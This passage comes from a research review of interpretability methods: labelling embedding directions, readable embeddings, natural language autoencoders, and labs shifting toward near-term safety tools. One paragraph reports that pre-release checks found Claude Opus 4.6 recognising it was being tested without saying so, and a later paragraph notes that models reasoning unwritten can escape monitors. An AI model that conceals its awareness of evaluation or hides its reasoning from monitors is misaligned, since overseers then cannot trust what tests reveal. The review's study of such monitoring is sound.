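However, the classifier's decisions were poor. Kim and colleagues checked them against reference labels for 233 entries, which one of the paper's authors had assigned with help from a language model. On a version of F1 that weights each category equally, the researchers' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 entries were harder than average, since the system had picked many of them because they were ambiguous, but the totals in the table are still only rough estimates.

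The study gives stronger evidence that relying on automatic scores can leave incoherent entries undetected. Some of the reference entries had no coherent pattern. A method that used only these scores recognised 10 percent of those entries and passed 58 percent as well explained, while the sessions with human researchers caught 67 to 87 percent.

People also make mistakes when they judge labels. One researcher read the proposed label "missing" before looking at the examples, found few matches and rejected it. Later, the same researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. The pattern may have been easy to overlook, but Kim and colleagues think that reading the label first biased the judgement. "No coherent pattern" therefore means only that a researcher did not see one in the available examples.

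### Unlabelled directions can still matter

People can sometimes see that pictures belong together without being able to say why. Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, tested this with brain scans of a person looking at thousands of photographs. They applied PCA to the brain responses and took the set of photographs at one end of each axis. Other people then compared each set with a random one and chose the set whose pictures were more alike.

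They did better than chance on 18 of the 40 axes tested, including axis 90, whose photographs had no obvious theme. The 18 were spread throughout the first 100 axes, even though the first few explained most of the variance.

This is evidence that people can detect similarity they can't name, at least along axes derived from brain data. But the test used only the photographs that scored highest on each axis and compared them only with random photographs. Random directions in BERT also produced sets of similar sentences, so some random directions in the brain data might pass this test too.

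Evidence from artificial networks also suggests that unlabelled directions are useful. In vision models, dimensions that people couldn't interpret contributed about as much to the similarity structure as those they could, and Latent Terms used SAE entries for search without needing to name them.

Researchers also sometimes label directions that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They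 recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For labels, an obvious comparison is to run the same procedure on an untrained network.

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about an SAE feature: that the SAE has recovered a true feature of the data, that the description predicts when the feature is active or what it does, that the model itself uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. Each claim needs its own evidence. They consider the evidence for a description weak if the description is based only on selected active examples, moderate if it predicts whether the feature is active on unseen examples, and stronger if it also distinguishes the feature from similar ones and survives attempts to find counterexamples.

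A direction's usefulness also depends on the task. Removing information about which language a text is in can improve search across languages, while strengthening it helps make a model answer in a chosen language. On a benchmark for the second task, a plain difference vector scored 84.5, while a version based on SAE entries scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come from the SAE alone, but readable features don't guarantee better control.

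### Embeddings built to be readable

Instead of labelling the directions of an existing embedding, researchers can build a new one whose coordinates have known definitions. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, define each coordinate by an example. They choose 200 to 500 "anchor texts" and represent any new text by its cosine similarity to each:

*s*ⱼ = cosine similarity of Enc(*a*ⱼ) and Enc(*t*),

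where *a*ⱼ is an anchor, *t* is the new text, and Enc is an ordinary embedding model. If we scale all the embeddings to length 1, *s*ⱼ is the projection of the new text's embedding on the anchor's direction. Each of these directions therefore comes with a whole text as its label.

LDIR selects its anchors from about 6.8 million sentences. It chooses them to be far apart in the embedding space, because similar anchors would give nearly identical coordinates. This table compares LDIR with AnglE, the ordinary model it uses here, and with some other readable embeddings. The similarity score measures agreement with human ratings of sentence pairs, and the search score measures how high relevant documents rank. Both are out of 100.

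| Embedding | Coordinates | Similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 |
| LDIR with AnglE | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 |
| LDIR with AnglE | 200 | 82.0 | – |
| Answers to yes/no questions (CQG-MBQA) | 9,614 | 77.6 | – |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 |

LDIR loses only 3 points on similarity but almost 10 on search. One likely reason is that 500 projections can't capture everything in a 1,024-dimensional space, and search may depend more on the missing details. The coordinates are also ambiguous, since a similarity of 0.83 to an anchor about a football match could reflect the sport, the city or the writing style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is less explicit than the answer to a question.

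In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) set each coordinate to 1 or 0 for a "yes" or "no" answer to a question such as "Does the input mention time?" But detailed embeddings need thousands of questions, more than anyone wants to read.

To reduce how much a person has to read, the researchers divided about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, divided each cluster into five, and repeated this second step twice more. A language model wrote questions that separate each cluster from the others. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 213 questions remained at the top level, 861 at the second, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. They linked each specific question to a more general one. If two texts both get a "yes" for several questions about kinds of fly, a reader can look at one question about insects instead.

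More detailed levels gave better results on similarity, clustering and search, but the reader had to check more questions. Accuracy improved only slightly from the third level to the fourth, while the number of questions rose sharply, so Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise. Replacing specific questions with general ones gave the reader less to read without changing the embedding.

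Their measure of readability counts the questions but doesn't test whether readers understand the comparison better. The answers can also be wrong, because a trained model predicts them from an ordinary embedding. As with LDIR, the new coordinates are readable, but most directions in the original embedding remain unlabelled.

### Translating whole activations into text

Another option is to describe a whole internal vector without first dividing it into directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of a language model. One copy turns a vector from inside the original model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

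Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows exactly what a vector encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. If a description allows an accurate reconstruction of the vector, it must contain much of the same information.

A person could still misunderstand the description. It could include a false detail that helps the reconstruction, or use words in a way that only the second copy can interpret. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model recognised that it was in a test but didn't mention it. The team supported these findings with independent methods.

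A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a language model represents there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an early result on an improved version that discards noisy parts of the data and filters out spurious words.

Anthropic has since made this kind of work a higher priority. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into readable components. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving more practical. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team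 doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Lindsey also gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so checking only what they write may miss more. The team also needs to investigate why models have behaved badly in particular cases. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

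These decisions reflect what the teams think is most useful now, so they are not evidence that the remaining directions are meaningless. Cammarata is much more optimistic about explaining whole networks and argues that researchers should study the neurons directly. If the Qwen3-32B estimates hold up under stricter tests of the labels, much of the difficulty may have come from older models and poor tools.
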